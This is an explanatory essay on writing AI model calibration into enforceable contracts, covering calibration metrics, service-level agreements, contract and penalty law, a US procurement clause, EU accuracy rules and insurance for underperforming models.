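# Calibration as an enforceable contract term for deployed AI

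## Calibration, service-level agreements and what a court can verify

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. An AI model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts by 1950, and machine-learning researchers later adapted the idea to classifiers and language models.

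Businesses now buy decisions from AI models as a service, often with a confidence figure attached to each answer. A customer who acts on that figure can lose money when it is wrong. Can the provider promise calibration in the contract, and can the customer collect when the promise fails? Service contracts already contain similar promises. A hosting company, for example, promises that its servers will respond 99.9% of the time and refunds part of the fee if they do not. But anyone with a clock can measure downtime, whereas measuring calibration requires many cases and a record of the correct answer to each.

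### An insurer and its claims model

An insurer might send 10,000 claims a month to a provider's model. For each claim, the model returns a decision (pay or refuse) and a confidence in that decision. In the contract, the provider promises that decisions marked 90% are right nine times in ten.

The insurer wants this promise because the confidence figure determines which claims go to a human. Suppose a human review costs $30 and always reaches the right answer, while a wrong decision costs $200. Accepting a decision at confidence *p* then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $200, which is below $30 when *p* is above 85%. The insurer accepts decisions above that threshold and reviews the rest.

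*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the reported probability alone can change a decision. It tests two interfaces of a hosted decision service on small puzzles in which the exact probability of an event follows from the evidence. In one puzzle the exact probability was 0.694, but one interface returned 0.84 and the other 0.97. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and deferring to a human as a loss of 0.10, the right rule is to act at 90% or more. The first figure therefore leads to a deferral, with a loss of 0.10, and the second to an answer, with an expected loss of about 0.31. Across 1,000 puzzles, switching interfaces changed the action 32.8% of the time. These puzzles are artificial, and insurance claims have no exact probabilities to check against, but the insurer relies on the same mechanism.

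A promise about accuracy would not protect the insurer. The three invented models below are each right on 8,000 of the 10,000 claims, so each would satisfy an 80% accuracy clause.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right decisions | Insurer's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 6,000 claims at 90%, 4,000 at 65% | 5,400 and 2,600 | $240,000 |
| Flat | 10,000 claims at 80% | 8,000 | $300,000 |
| Misleading | 6,000 claims at 90%, 4,000 at 65% | 4,800 and 3,200 | $360,000 |

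With the graded model, the insurer loses $120,000 to 600 errors on the claims it accepts and pays $120,000 for 4,000 reviews. The flat model never reaches the 85% threshold, so the insurer reviews every claim and spends as much as it would with no model. The misleading model is worse than no model because the insurer accepts 6,000 decisions in good faith and 1,200 of them are wrong.

### Measures of calibration and of usefulness

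The usual machine-learning definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level *c*, it is correct in a proportion *c* of the cases to which it gives that confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten predictions at a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are.

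To turn this into a single number, researchers sort the cases into bands of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th of *M* bands, acc is the share of right answers in the band and conf is the average stated confidence there. For the misleading model the sum is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.65|, or 0.12. For the graded model it is zero. The formula uses averages because real confidences differ within a band. In Pavlovic's nine-picture example, three pictures fall in the top band with an average confidence of 0.87, and the model labels two of them correctly. That gap of 0.20, weighted by three-ninths, accounts for most of the total ECE of about 0.10. Scientific papers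 still commonly report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), although its value depends on where one draws the bands.

The flat model also has an ECE of zero, because it states 80% every time and is right 80% of the time. It lacks sharpness, since its stated probabilities never move away from the average rate and so can't tell one case from another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as calibration allows. Their usual example of a calibrated forecast that lacks sharpness is the climatological forecast, which gives the historical average for the date. They also point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, whereas sharpness depends only on the forecasts. The insurer can therefore count how many claims came back marked 90% on the day they arrive,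 months before anyone knows which decisions were right.

The Brier score captures both properties. In its modern two-outcome form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so a decision marked 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over the month, the graded model averages 0.145, the flat model 0.16 and the misleading model 0.175. This order matches the order of the insurer's costs, whereas ECE gave the graded and flat models the same score.

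The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts from a period with three wet days. On the modern scale, which halves his scores, the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.21. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities at or near 0% or 100%.

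His other worry was "playing the system", in which forecasters announce whatever scores well instead of what they expect. A scoring rule that removes the temptation is called proper: the forecaster's best expected score comes from stating her true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept, in 1956. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected score is

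$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Her stated probability *p* doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. If the rule instead used the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so she would do better by exaggerating. A contract that ties money to a score would need a rule that rewards honesty, since a provider has more reason than a weather bureau to study the formula.

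### The parts of a service-level agreement

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a service contract that sets how good the service has to be. Cloud computing has a fairly settled vocabulary for these agreements. ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Cloud computing — Service level agreement (SLA) framework* (2016) defines a service-level objective as a commitment about one specific, quantitative characteristic of the service. A metric is the set of conditions and rules for measuring that characteristic and interpreting the result. A remedy is the compensation available to the customer if the provider misses the objective. The standard covers exceptions and the claims process in separate clauses.

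In an uptime promise, for example, the metric is the share of minutes in which the servers respond, and the target might be 99.9%. If the measuring period is a calendar month, that target permits about 43 minutes of downtime. The exclusions cover announced maintenance, and the remedy might be a tenth of the monthly fee. Digital Watch's *ISO/IEC 19086-2:2018 Cloud computing*, a summary of a companion standard on metrics, warns that providers may manipulate the definition of "availability", because metrics written in plain language are often incomplete or ambiguous.

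AI services fit this template poorly. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, reviewed the formal languages that software engineers use to write SLAs and found that none accounted for drifting quality or uncertain measurements. They propose a language that does. Each objective compares a metric with a threshold, subject to preconditions, and the metric can be an average over a stated window. For example, their sample agreement requires the average wait for the first piece of output to stay under one second across the last ten messages. A metric can also include an uncertainty value, and a separate drift metric subtracts one window's average from the next.

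A calibration commitment can have the same parts as a service-level agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a practical guide to small, fast decision models, proposes that the team running a model publish a calibration metric with a threshold (for instance, an ECE of at most 0.05), the population of cases it covers, a schedule for rechecking it, and a fallback if the model fails, such as sending every decision to a slower, more careful system. The guide calls this a "probability contract" and credits the term to Chen and Li, who use it more narrowly to mean a specification of the event a reported probability refers to, the evidence it is based on, and the rules of probability the reports must obey.

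The guide compares its scheme to the latency targets in SLAs and describes the objective as enforceable while the model runs. By this it means enforcement by software, among teams that build on one another's models. In its example, no money changes hands and nobody has to convince an outsider. The insurer and its provider are separate firms with opposed interests in the result, so for them the fallback is only a partial remedy.

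### What the parties see and what a court can establish

The insurer's underlying problem is what economists call moral hazard, the temptation to save on effort or quality when the other side cannot see it. To keep a model calibrated, the provider has to collect fresh cases, compare the model's confidences with outcomes and adjust the model, but the insurer gets most of the benefit.

The standard answer is to pay for results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared that year, sets out the classic model. An agent chooses an effort *a*, which the principal cannot observe. The principal receives a benefit *b*(*a*) + ε, where ε is random noise, and ties the agent's pay to that benefit. Because of the noise, a provider that dislikes risk will charge more for a contract under which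 an unlucky month triggers a refund, so stronger incentives come with a higher price. The parties can ease this trade-off by applying Holmström's informativeness principle, under which pay should depend on any additional signal that carries information about effort, including signals that help separate effort from luck. For example, if the provider's model also became overconfident that month at other insurers with similar claims, bad luck is a less likely explanation for its overconfidence at this one.

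All of this assumes a measure that is both observable and verifiable. A fact is observable if the two parties can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a court or another third party. Facts are often observable without being verifiable. For example, after working together for a year, the insurer's claims manager and the provider's engineer may both know that the confidences have been inflated since the last update, but be unable to prove it to a judge.

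Sanford Grossman and Hart built a theory on this gap in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it. If the parties can see investments, costs and benefits but outsiders cannot, a contract cannot usefully tie payments to them, and it stays incomplete. Contracts also stay incomplete because nobody can list every future contingency. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that contracts could get around both obstacles through "message games", in which the parties report what they know under rules that make it in their interest to tell the truth. Hart and Moore replied that these games can fail when the parties are free to renegotiate. The Academy's paper treats the dispute as unsettled, but adds that real firms do not write message games into their contracts.

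On this theory, firms allocate control instead. The party with the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open has bargaining power, which gives it a reason to invest. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the idea to privatised public services and found that a contractor who controls the operation tends to cut costs too far when the contract cannot specify quality. A hosted model is a close parallel, because the provider decides which version runs and could substitute a cheaper one whose decisions look much the same but whose confidences are less well calibrated. An insurer with no verifiable calibration term would want control rights instead, such as notice of updates, access for an auditor, and freedom to leave at short notice.

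Lawyers tend to treat verifiability as a matter of degree. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe a fact as non-verifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the contract term is worth as an incentive. Parties can spend money at the front end, on drafting precise terms, or at the back end, on arguing over vague ones. In their example, if a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the court only has to choose between the seller's evidence of the weight and the buyer's. If the contract instead calls for "merchantable quality", the court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality. A promise of "well-calibrated confidence" raises the same problem, while "Of the decisions marked 90% in a calendar month, nine in ten shall be right" is much closer to specifying a weight.

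AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, an essay from an American think tank, doubts that data logs, model weights or a model's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. That is a serious problem for anyone who has to show why an AI system acted as it did, but a calibration claim needs less evidence. The insurer has to produce a list of the system's confidences, which both sides can record on delivery, and a list of outcomes, then count how often the system was right at each level of confidence. The parties should rarely dispute the confidences, but they will dispute the outcomes, because whether a claim deserved payment is often the kind of question that insurers and courts spend their time on.

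### What an enforceable term needs

For the insurer to collect on a broken promise, its contract has to settle six matters.

1. It needs a defined metric. Chen and Li note that a confidence field counts as a probability only if its documented meaning supports that reading. The contract has to state what the 90% refers to, and whether a decision at 89.6% belongs with the 90s.

2. It needs a test with known error rates. Suppose the model's true rate is exactly 90% and errors are independent. Among 6,000 decisions, the number of right ones will still typically vary by about 23 either side of 5,400. A literal nine-in-ten rule would therefore find a blameless provider in breach in nearly half of all months.

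3. It needs labels that both sides trust. Someone has to decide what the right answer to each claim was, and the insurer, which holds the files, is also the party that would receive the refund.

4. It needs a rule for changed conditions. A hailstorm or a new type of policy can send the model claims unlike any on which the provider tested it, and the contract should assign that risk before the storm.

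5. It needs resistance to gaming. A provider that switched to the flat model would never break the promise about decisions marked 90%, because it would never issue one.

6. It needs a remedy. Tracing the loss from each misplaced confidence would be slow and expensive, which favours what lawyers call liquidated damages, a sum or formula that the parties fix when they sign. The amount has to exceed what the provider saves by letting calibration slide, or paying it becomes the cheaper option.

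## What AI contracts, contract law and insurers support today

Large AI providers' financial guarantees usually cover availability and sometimes speed. The customer bears the risk of wrong answers. The closest things to a calibration term are in a new US government procurement clause, in European rules on declaring accuracy, and in a small insurance market for models that underperform.

### What the large providers promise

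OpenAI's *API Scale Tier* describes an offering that lets large customers buy a set volume of text per minute on one model snapshot (a specific version of a model) for at least 30 days, with a 99.9% uptime SLA. OpenAI says it designed the tier to provide faster and steadier output, which is weaker than guaranteeing it. For a customer who relies on confidence figures, the fixed snapshot may matter more than the uptime, because an unannounced model change can worsen calibration.

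Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, credits customers when uptime falls below a set level. *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, a guide from Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts, lists the credit as 10% of the month's Azure OpenAI charge if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. Customers who reserve capacity also get a latency SLA. The guide criticizes the uptime measure for recording only whether the service answered.

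Credits of this size would do little for the insurer in the earlier example. Suppose it pays its provider $20,000 a month. On the claims the insurer accepted, the misleading model made 600 more errors than its stated confidence implied. Each error cost the insurer $200, for a total loss of $120,000. Even if the top Azure rate applied to calibration, the credit would be only $5,000.

Many customers have less than this. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes companies that commit around $500,000 a year on standard terms with no uptime guarantee and no credits. The consultancy sells help with this problem, but it also describes a financial firm that had no SLA during a four-hour outage and had to negotiate one afterwards.

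A promise about speed can also be hard to check. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who paid extra for a tier with a latency commitment reported that neither the responses nor the usage dashboard included the figures needed to verify it. Customers can time their own requests, but those timings include delays on their own networks, so the two sides could disagree about whose measurements to use. A calibration term avoids this dispute if both parties log each confidence figure when it arrives.

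The terms' provisions on correctness are mostly disclaimers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded a disclaimer of output accuracy in OpenAI's business terms in May. OpenAI's *Service Terms* provide no warranties at all for alpha, beta and preview features. A new confidence feature might well reach customers first as a preview, without any warranty. The 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms disclaimed any warranty that outputs were accurate and left customers to judge when a human should review them. Google's cloud terms of the same period warned that generated output might be inaccurate.

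The same companies do accept some risk over what their models produce. All four have offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. But a lawsuit is easy to verify, and the provider can control the defence. Inaccuracy is a matter of degree and partly disputed, and it depends heavily on what the customer asks the model to do.

### Paying for results

Some sellers of AI customer service charge by outcome. Intercom, a software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom does not charge for conversations that the agent hands to a human.

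Charging per resolution transfers risk to the seller, but it doesn't measure correctness. If a customer believes a confident wrong answer and closes the window, the seller can still bill for a resolution. The seller also earns nothing when its agent admits doubt and passes the case on.

The same effect would occur if the insurer paid $1 for each claim that went through without human review. The graded model, which marks 6,000 claims at 90%, would earn its provider $6,000. A model that marked all 10,000 claims at 90% would earn its provider $10,000, although it would be right on only 80% of them. Result-based pricing therefore rewards overconfidence unless the definition of "result" includes being right.

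### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US federal agencies. Its clause GSAR 552.239-7001 is one of the most detailed published attempts by a large buyer to set terms for model quality. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. After industry criticism, it published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. It issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026.

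The General Services Administration (GSA) clause covers contracts in which the government buys a system with a large language model as a material feature and government data passes through the model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. A federal buyer can therefore avoid some of the disclaimers that bind a private buyer.

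The three versions differ most in how firmly they bind the contractor. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports on the final one.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
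| Notice of a change that degrades performance or truthfulness | Seven days from identifying it | Seven days, or as soon as practicable for unplanned changes | Seven days from identifying it |
| Government's own benchmarks | Allowed at any time, with no duty to disclose them | Disclosure only if the government cites bias as grounds for adverse action | Allowed on the system as deployed |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |
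| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a share of contract value set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), a blog post that urges private buyers to copy parts of the clause, points out that the seven days run from identification, so the customer may hear of a change only after it has done damage. A provider that never compares its confidences with outcomes will also never identify a decline in calibration, so it will never owe a notice of one. The contract therefore also needs to require the provider to check calibration, for example once a month on an agreed sample.

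Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government run it alongside its successor, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These periods, which were already in the March draft, give a buyer time to test if it has data to test with. New claims take months to settle, so the insurer could not wait for their outcomes, but it could send both models a few thousand closed claims and compare their confidences with decisions it already knows to be right or wrong. The provider must not have used those claims to build the new model.

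Contractors often don't control the model they sell. If a third-party provider retires a model, the contractor has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. Law Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30, with 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down the same day. A customer that relied on Evals would have had to rebuild its tests just when it might need them.

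For calibration, the most useful part of the clause is the right to run benchmarks. The right covers the system as deployed and configured for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. Testing a separate demonstration version would not be enough, because two interfaces to one service can give different probabilities for the same event, as they did in Chen and Li's puzzles. The assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to include a Brier score or an ECE.

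The consequences of a bad result are less clear. The clause has no calibration threshold, so an agency that found its model badly overconfident could suspend use but would have no scale of refunds to apply. The 25% figure is a cap on what the contractor owes towards decommissioning costs after a termination for cause, not a payment for wrong answers.

One sentence of the final clause comes close to requiring calibration in words. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Because "must" is repeated, it is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also qualifies the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The sentence also doesn't specify how much uncertainty the model should express. A model could arguably comply by ending every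 answer with a warning that it might be mistaken, but the warning would be as uninformative as the flat model's 80% on every claim.

Vagueness was a common complaint about the drafts, and some critics still raise it about the final clause. BSA, a software industry association, had asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a later report on reactions to the final clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, questioned what "unsolicited ideological content" means and asked for requirements that contractors can understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an administration could still read the accuracy language broadly to pressure vendors. A numerical calibration test would make that harder, because an official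 would need the logged confidences and outcomes to support a finding of breach.

### Accuracy declarations in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some providers to disclose accuracy figures that could be used in a contract. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the accuracy level that the provider tested and the customer can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

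Neither article mentions calibration. "Accuracy" could include a calibration measure, and the Act leaves the choice of metric largely to providers and technical standards. But a provider that declared only the share of right answers would give the insurer the one figure that did not distinguish the three invented models. The Act also might not apply to the insurer, because its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling.

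Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Public bodies that want these duties in a contract can use the EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a Commission-backed group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The parties write the accuracy levels and metrics into an annex, where a buyer could include a calibration target. But the main contract covers payment and liability, so the buyer would have to draft its own remedy for a missed target.

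### Languages for writing AI service agreements

Software can monitor an agreement automatically if the parties write it in a formal language. In 2021, Hong-Linh Truong and Tri-Minh Nguyen proposed QoA4ML (QoA stands for "quality of analytics"), a framework that extends service contracts to machine learning. Besides the usual constraints on response time, these contracts can include constraints on things such as data quality and prediction accuracy. Monitoring software collects the measurements and checks them against the constraints. The parties could calculate a calibration figure separately and feed it in as another measurement, but they would first have to agree on the formula and the source of the outcome data.

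AgentSLA, the language from Jouneaux and Cabot, is more restrictive. Its quality model lists accuracy, precision and recall under correctness and has no entry for calibration. Users cannot add their own metrics, and the software that validates an agreement checks each metric type against the built-in list. Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge this limitation and plan to let users define how to compute new metrics.

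A reader could mistake two of the language's fields for the model's confidence in an answer. Each metric has an "uncertainty" value, which allows for measurements that vary because the model does not behave the same way every time. Each supplier of measurements has a "confidence" value, set at 0.95 in the sample agreement, which describes how precise its measurements are.

If the designers open the list of metrics, a Brier score would fit the existing structure easily, because it is an average of one number per case and AgentSLA can already average a metric over a window. ECE would take more work because the software has to sort cases into bands before averaging. Either metric also needs the true outcome of each case, which a monitor can't get from the traffic between customer and model.

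### Certainty and warranty

No special law governs calibration promises, so a court would apply ordinary contract rules and first ask whether the term is certain enough to enforce. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to enforce an agreement to supply a van "on hire-purchase terms" because such terms could take many forms. In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), it had enforced an option to buy timber that left many details open, because past dealings and trade practice could supply them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, terms are reasonably certain if they provide a basis for deciding whether a breach occurred and what remedy to give.

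A promise of "well-calibrated confidence" would be hard to enforce as the judges enforced the timber contract, because there is no settled trade practice on how many confidence bands to use or how large a gap between confidence and accuracy to tolerate. A court might uphold the agreement by reading the phrase as a promise of reasonable care, but that would bring back the problem of proving effort. A formula with a threshold and a measuring period avoids the difficulty.

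A provider could also make a calibration promise without meaning to. Under section 2-313 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's statement of fact about goods becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". "Decisions marked 90% are right nine times in ten" is a statement of fact, whereas "industry-leading calibration" is closer to sales talk. The section covers goods, and a hosted model looks more like a service, so a court might apply the section only by analogy. The provider's standard terms may also exclude earlier statements and disclaim accuracy. A customer that relies on a calibration chart from a sales presentation is better protected if the contract includes the chart and the data behind it.

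### Damages, penalties and credits

Once a court accepts the promise, it has to decide whether to enforce the agreed payment. Common-law courts enforce a sum fixed in advance if it counts as liquidated damages, but not if it is a penalty. The two best-known versions of this rule differ in a way that matters for calibration.

In the United States, the *Restatement* requires the sum to be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The insurer has a good case for a fixed formula because tracing each loss would be expensive. The formula could set damages at $200 for each error beyond the number implied by the stated confidences. If 6,000 decisions in a month are marked 90%, the promise allows 600 errors. If there were 1,200 errors that month, the provider would owe $120,000, which matches the insurer's loss.

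A flat payment of $500,000 for any month below 90% would be much riskier to rely on. If the model were right 89% of the time, it would make 660 errors instead of 600. The extra 60 would cause a loss of $12,000, and the payment would be about forty times that. An American court could well call it a penalty, even if the parties chose the figure because a smaller one would not get the provider's attention.

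The UK Supreme Court allows more room for deterrence. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), it asked whether a term imposes a detriment out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. It upheld terms under which the seller of a stake in an advertising group lost the remaining instalments of the price after breaking a promise not to compete. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided in the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. An insurer could similarly argue that it has an interest in making the provider monitor calibration, beyond recovering the cost of individual errors.

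The court also confined the penalty rule to payments triggered by a breach. If the contract sets the price by a formula that pays the provider more in months with better scores, a low score may not be a breach, in which case the rule would not apply. Judges look at the substance of a term as well as its label, and would be suspicious of a huge "discount" for a trivial shortfall. Still, a performance-based price is often the safer way to write the term under English law.

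Service credits are a weaker remedy, and standard terms often make them the only one. Such a clause would leave the insurer with its $5,000 credit and no claim for the other $115,000. Courts can sometimes override these clauses. For goods, the Uniform Commercial Code allows other remedies if an exclusive one fails of its essential purpose, and the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits on liability in standard terms to be reasonable. But a customer cannot count on a court's help when both parties are businesses with lawyers. A customer with some bargaining power would do better to negotiate a larger credit for calibration and the right to leave after repeated breaches.

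### Binding expert determination

The parties can keep most calibration disputes away from a judge by naming an independent expert whose decision binds them. Businesses already do this to value shares or settle the accounts of a company they have sold. The procedure is usually quicker than a trial, and the expert can use her own knowledge instead of choosing between the expert witnesses each side has hired.

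English courts rarely reopen an expert's determination. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1989), the two sides' accountants could not agree on the amount of certain sales, so an independent accountancy firm determined it as an expert. The Court of Appeal held that the determination bound the parties because the firm had done what the contract asked, even if it had made a mistake. A determination does not bind the parties if the expert answers a different question or acts dishonestly. Many contracts also allow a challenge for "manifest error", meaning an obvious slip. US law varies by state. Delaware's courts, which hear many disputes between companies, distinguish an expert with authority over a specific factual question from an arbitrator who can resolve a wider legal dispute.

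The expert's instructions are important because the grounds for challenging her result are limited. For the insurer's contract, they would specify the files of logged confidences and accepted outcomes, the formula, how to treat missing cases and how to round, which leaves her little to do except calculate. If the parties also ask her to decide which of several hundred disputed claims deserved payment, they need someone who understands insurance as well as statistics, and the fee will be higher. She must apply the metric in the contract even if it was badly chosen.

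### Insurance against poor model performance

A small provider might be unable to pay $120,000 for one bad month. Insurers have begun to take on part of that risk. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, introduced its aiSure cover in 2018. In one version, an AI provider guarantees a performance level to its customers, and Munich Re reimburses the provider for payouts under that guarantee. Everyone must accept a metric and a threshold before the policy begins, and a calibration term requires the same agreement.

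To set a premium, an underwriter has to estimate how often the model will fall below the threshold. Suppose a provider guarantees that at least 88% of decisions marked 90% will be right, and the model's true rate is 90%. With 300 such decisions a month and independent errors, the model would fall below 88% by chance in about one month in ten. If the insurer paid $100,000 for each month below the threshold, its expected cost would be around $10,000 a month, before any allowance for the model getting worse. With 6,000 decisions a month, the model would almost never fall below the threshold by chance, and the underwriter could focus on whether the model or the claims might change.

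Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It covers legal claims from customers or other third parties harmed by an underperforming AI tool. In an example from the launch, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%. Whether the policy pays therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy, and Armilla's assessment of the model before the policy starts becomes part of the evidence.

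Accuracy and calibration can change independently. If the chatbot's accuracy fell to 85% and its stated confidence fell to match, it would still be calibrated, and a customer using a review threshold could send more answers to humans. If its accuracy stayed at 95% but its confidence on the hardest questions rose, a policy that pays out when accuracy drops would not pay. The insurer's misleading model had this second problem. It was right on 80% of claims, as promised, but still cost more than having no model.

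Newer entrants tie cover to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, insures AI agents and tests them against its certification standard, AIUC-1. Outside testing before a policy begins helps the underwriter avoid attracting mainly providers that already doubt their models. It does less to limit moral hazard once the policy is in force, so the policy also needs to require regular measurement by someone other than the provider and make the provider bear part of each loss.

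Ordinary business insurance may cover less than customers expect. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Companies whose insurers adopt them will need a specialist policy for the excluded risks. A policy that paid out for poor calibration would also need terms for kinds of cases on which nobody had tested the model, because an underwriter who has priced the risk of errors on motor claims will not want to pay for errors on marine claims.

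## How deployed models report confidence, and how well calibrated they are

Any guarantee or insurance policy on calibration depends on the confidence figure attached to each answer. Providers and customers can produce that figure in several ways, which differ in cost, in what the customer can check, and in how easily the figure can change after the contract is signed.

### Where the figure comes from

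A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels. It computes a raw score *z* for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the insurer's model gives "pay" a score of 2.2 and "refuse" a score of 0, softmax returns 90% for "pay". The formula doesn't ensure that the model is right on 90% of such claims. That depends on its training and on the claims it receives.

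Each time a language model adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If an insurer asks for a one-word decision on a claim, the probability of the token "pay" can serve as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the model divides its probability among different wordings. It might give 50% to "pay the claim" and 40% to "the claim is payable", so neither figure shows the 90% total for paying. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and once those steps point to "pay", the probability of that token may be close to 100% even if one of the steps was wrong.

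The customer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common order, in which the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, and then a confidence conditioned on both. The number is output text, so a second run can return a different one. The wording of the request also affects the number, so a contract based on stated confidence should include the exact prompt.

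Another method is to submit the same claim ten times and count. If seven of the answers are "pay", the confidence is 70%. Free-text answers need sorting first. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread across the groups. In its simplest version,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

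where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*. Ten answers that agree give 0, a seven-to-three split gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. These values are not probabilities, so someone still has to work out from past cases how often the model is right at each level. The method also misses any error that the model repeats every time.

Repeated sampling costs more, but perhaps not much more by the insurer's standards. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a review by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A claim with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost three cents, or $300 for a month's 10,000 claims. Ten samples per claim would raise this to $3,000, before any discount for repeated input, and the extra $2,700 would pay for 90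 human reviews.

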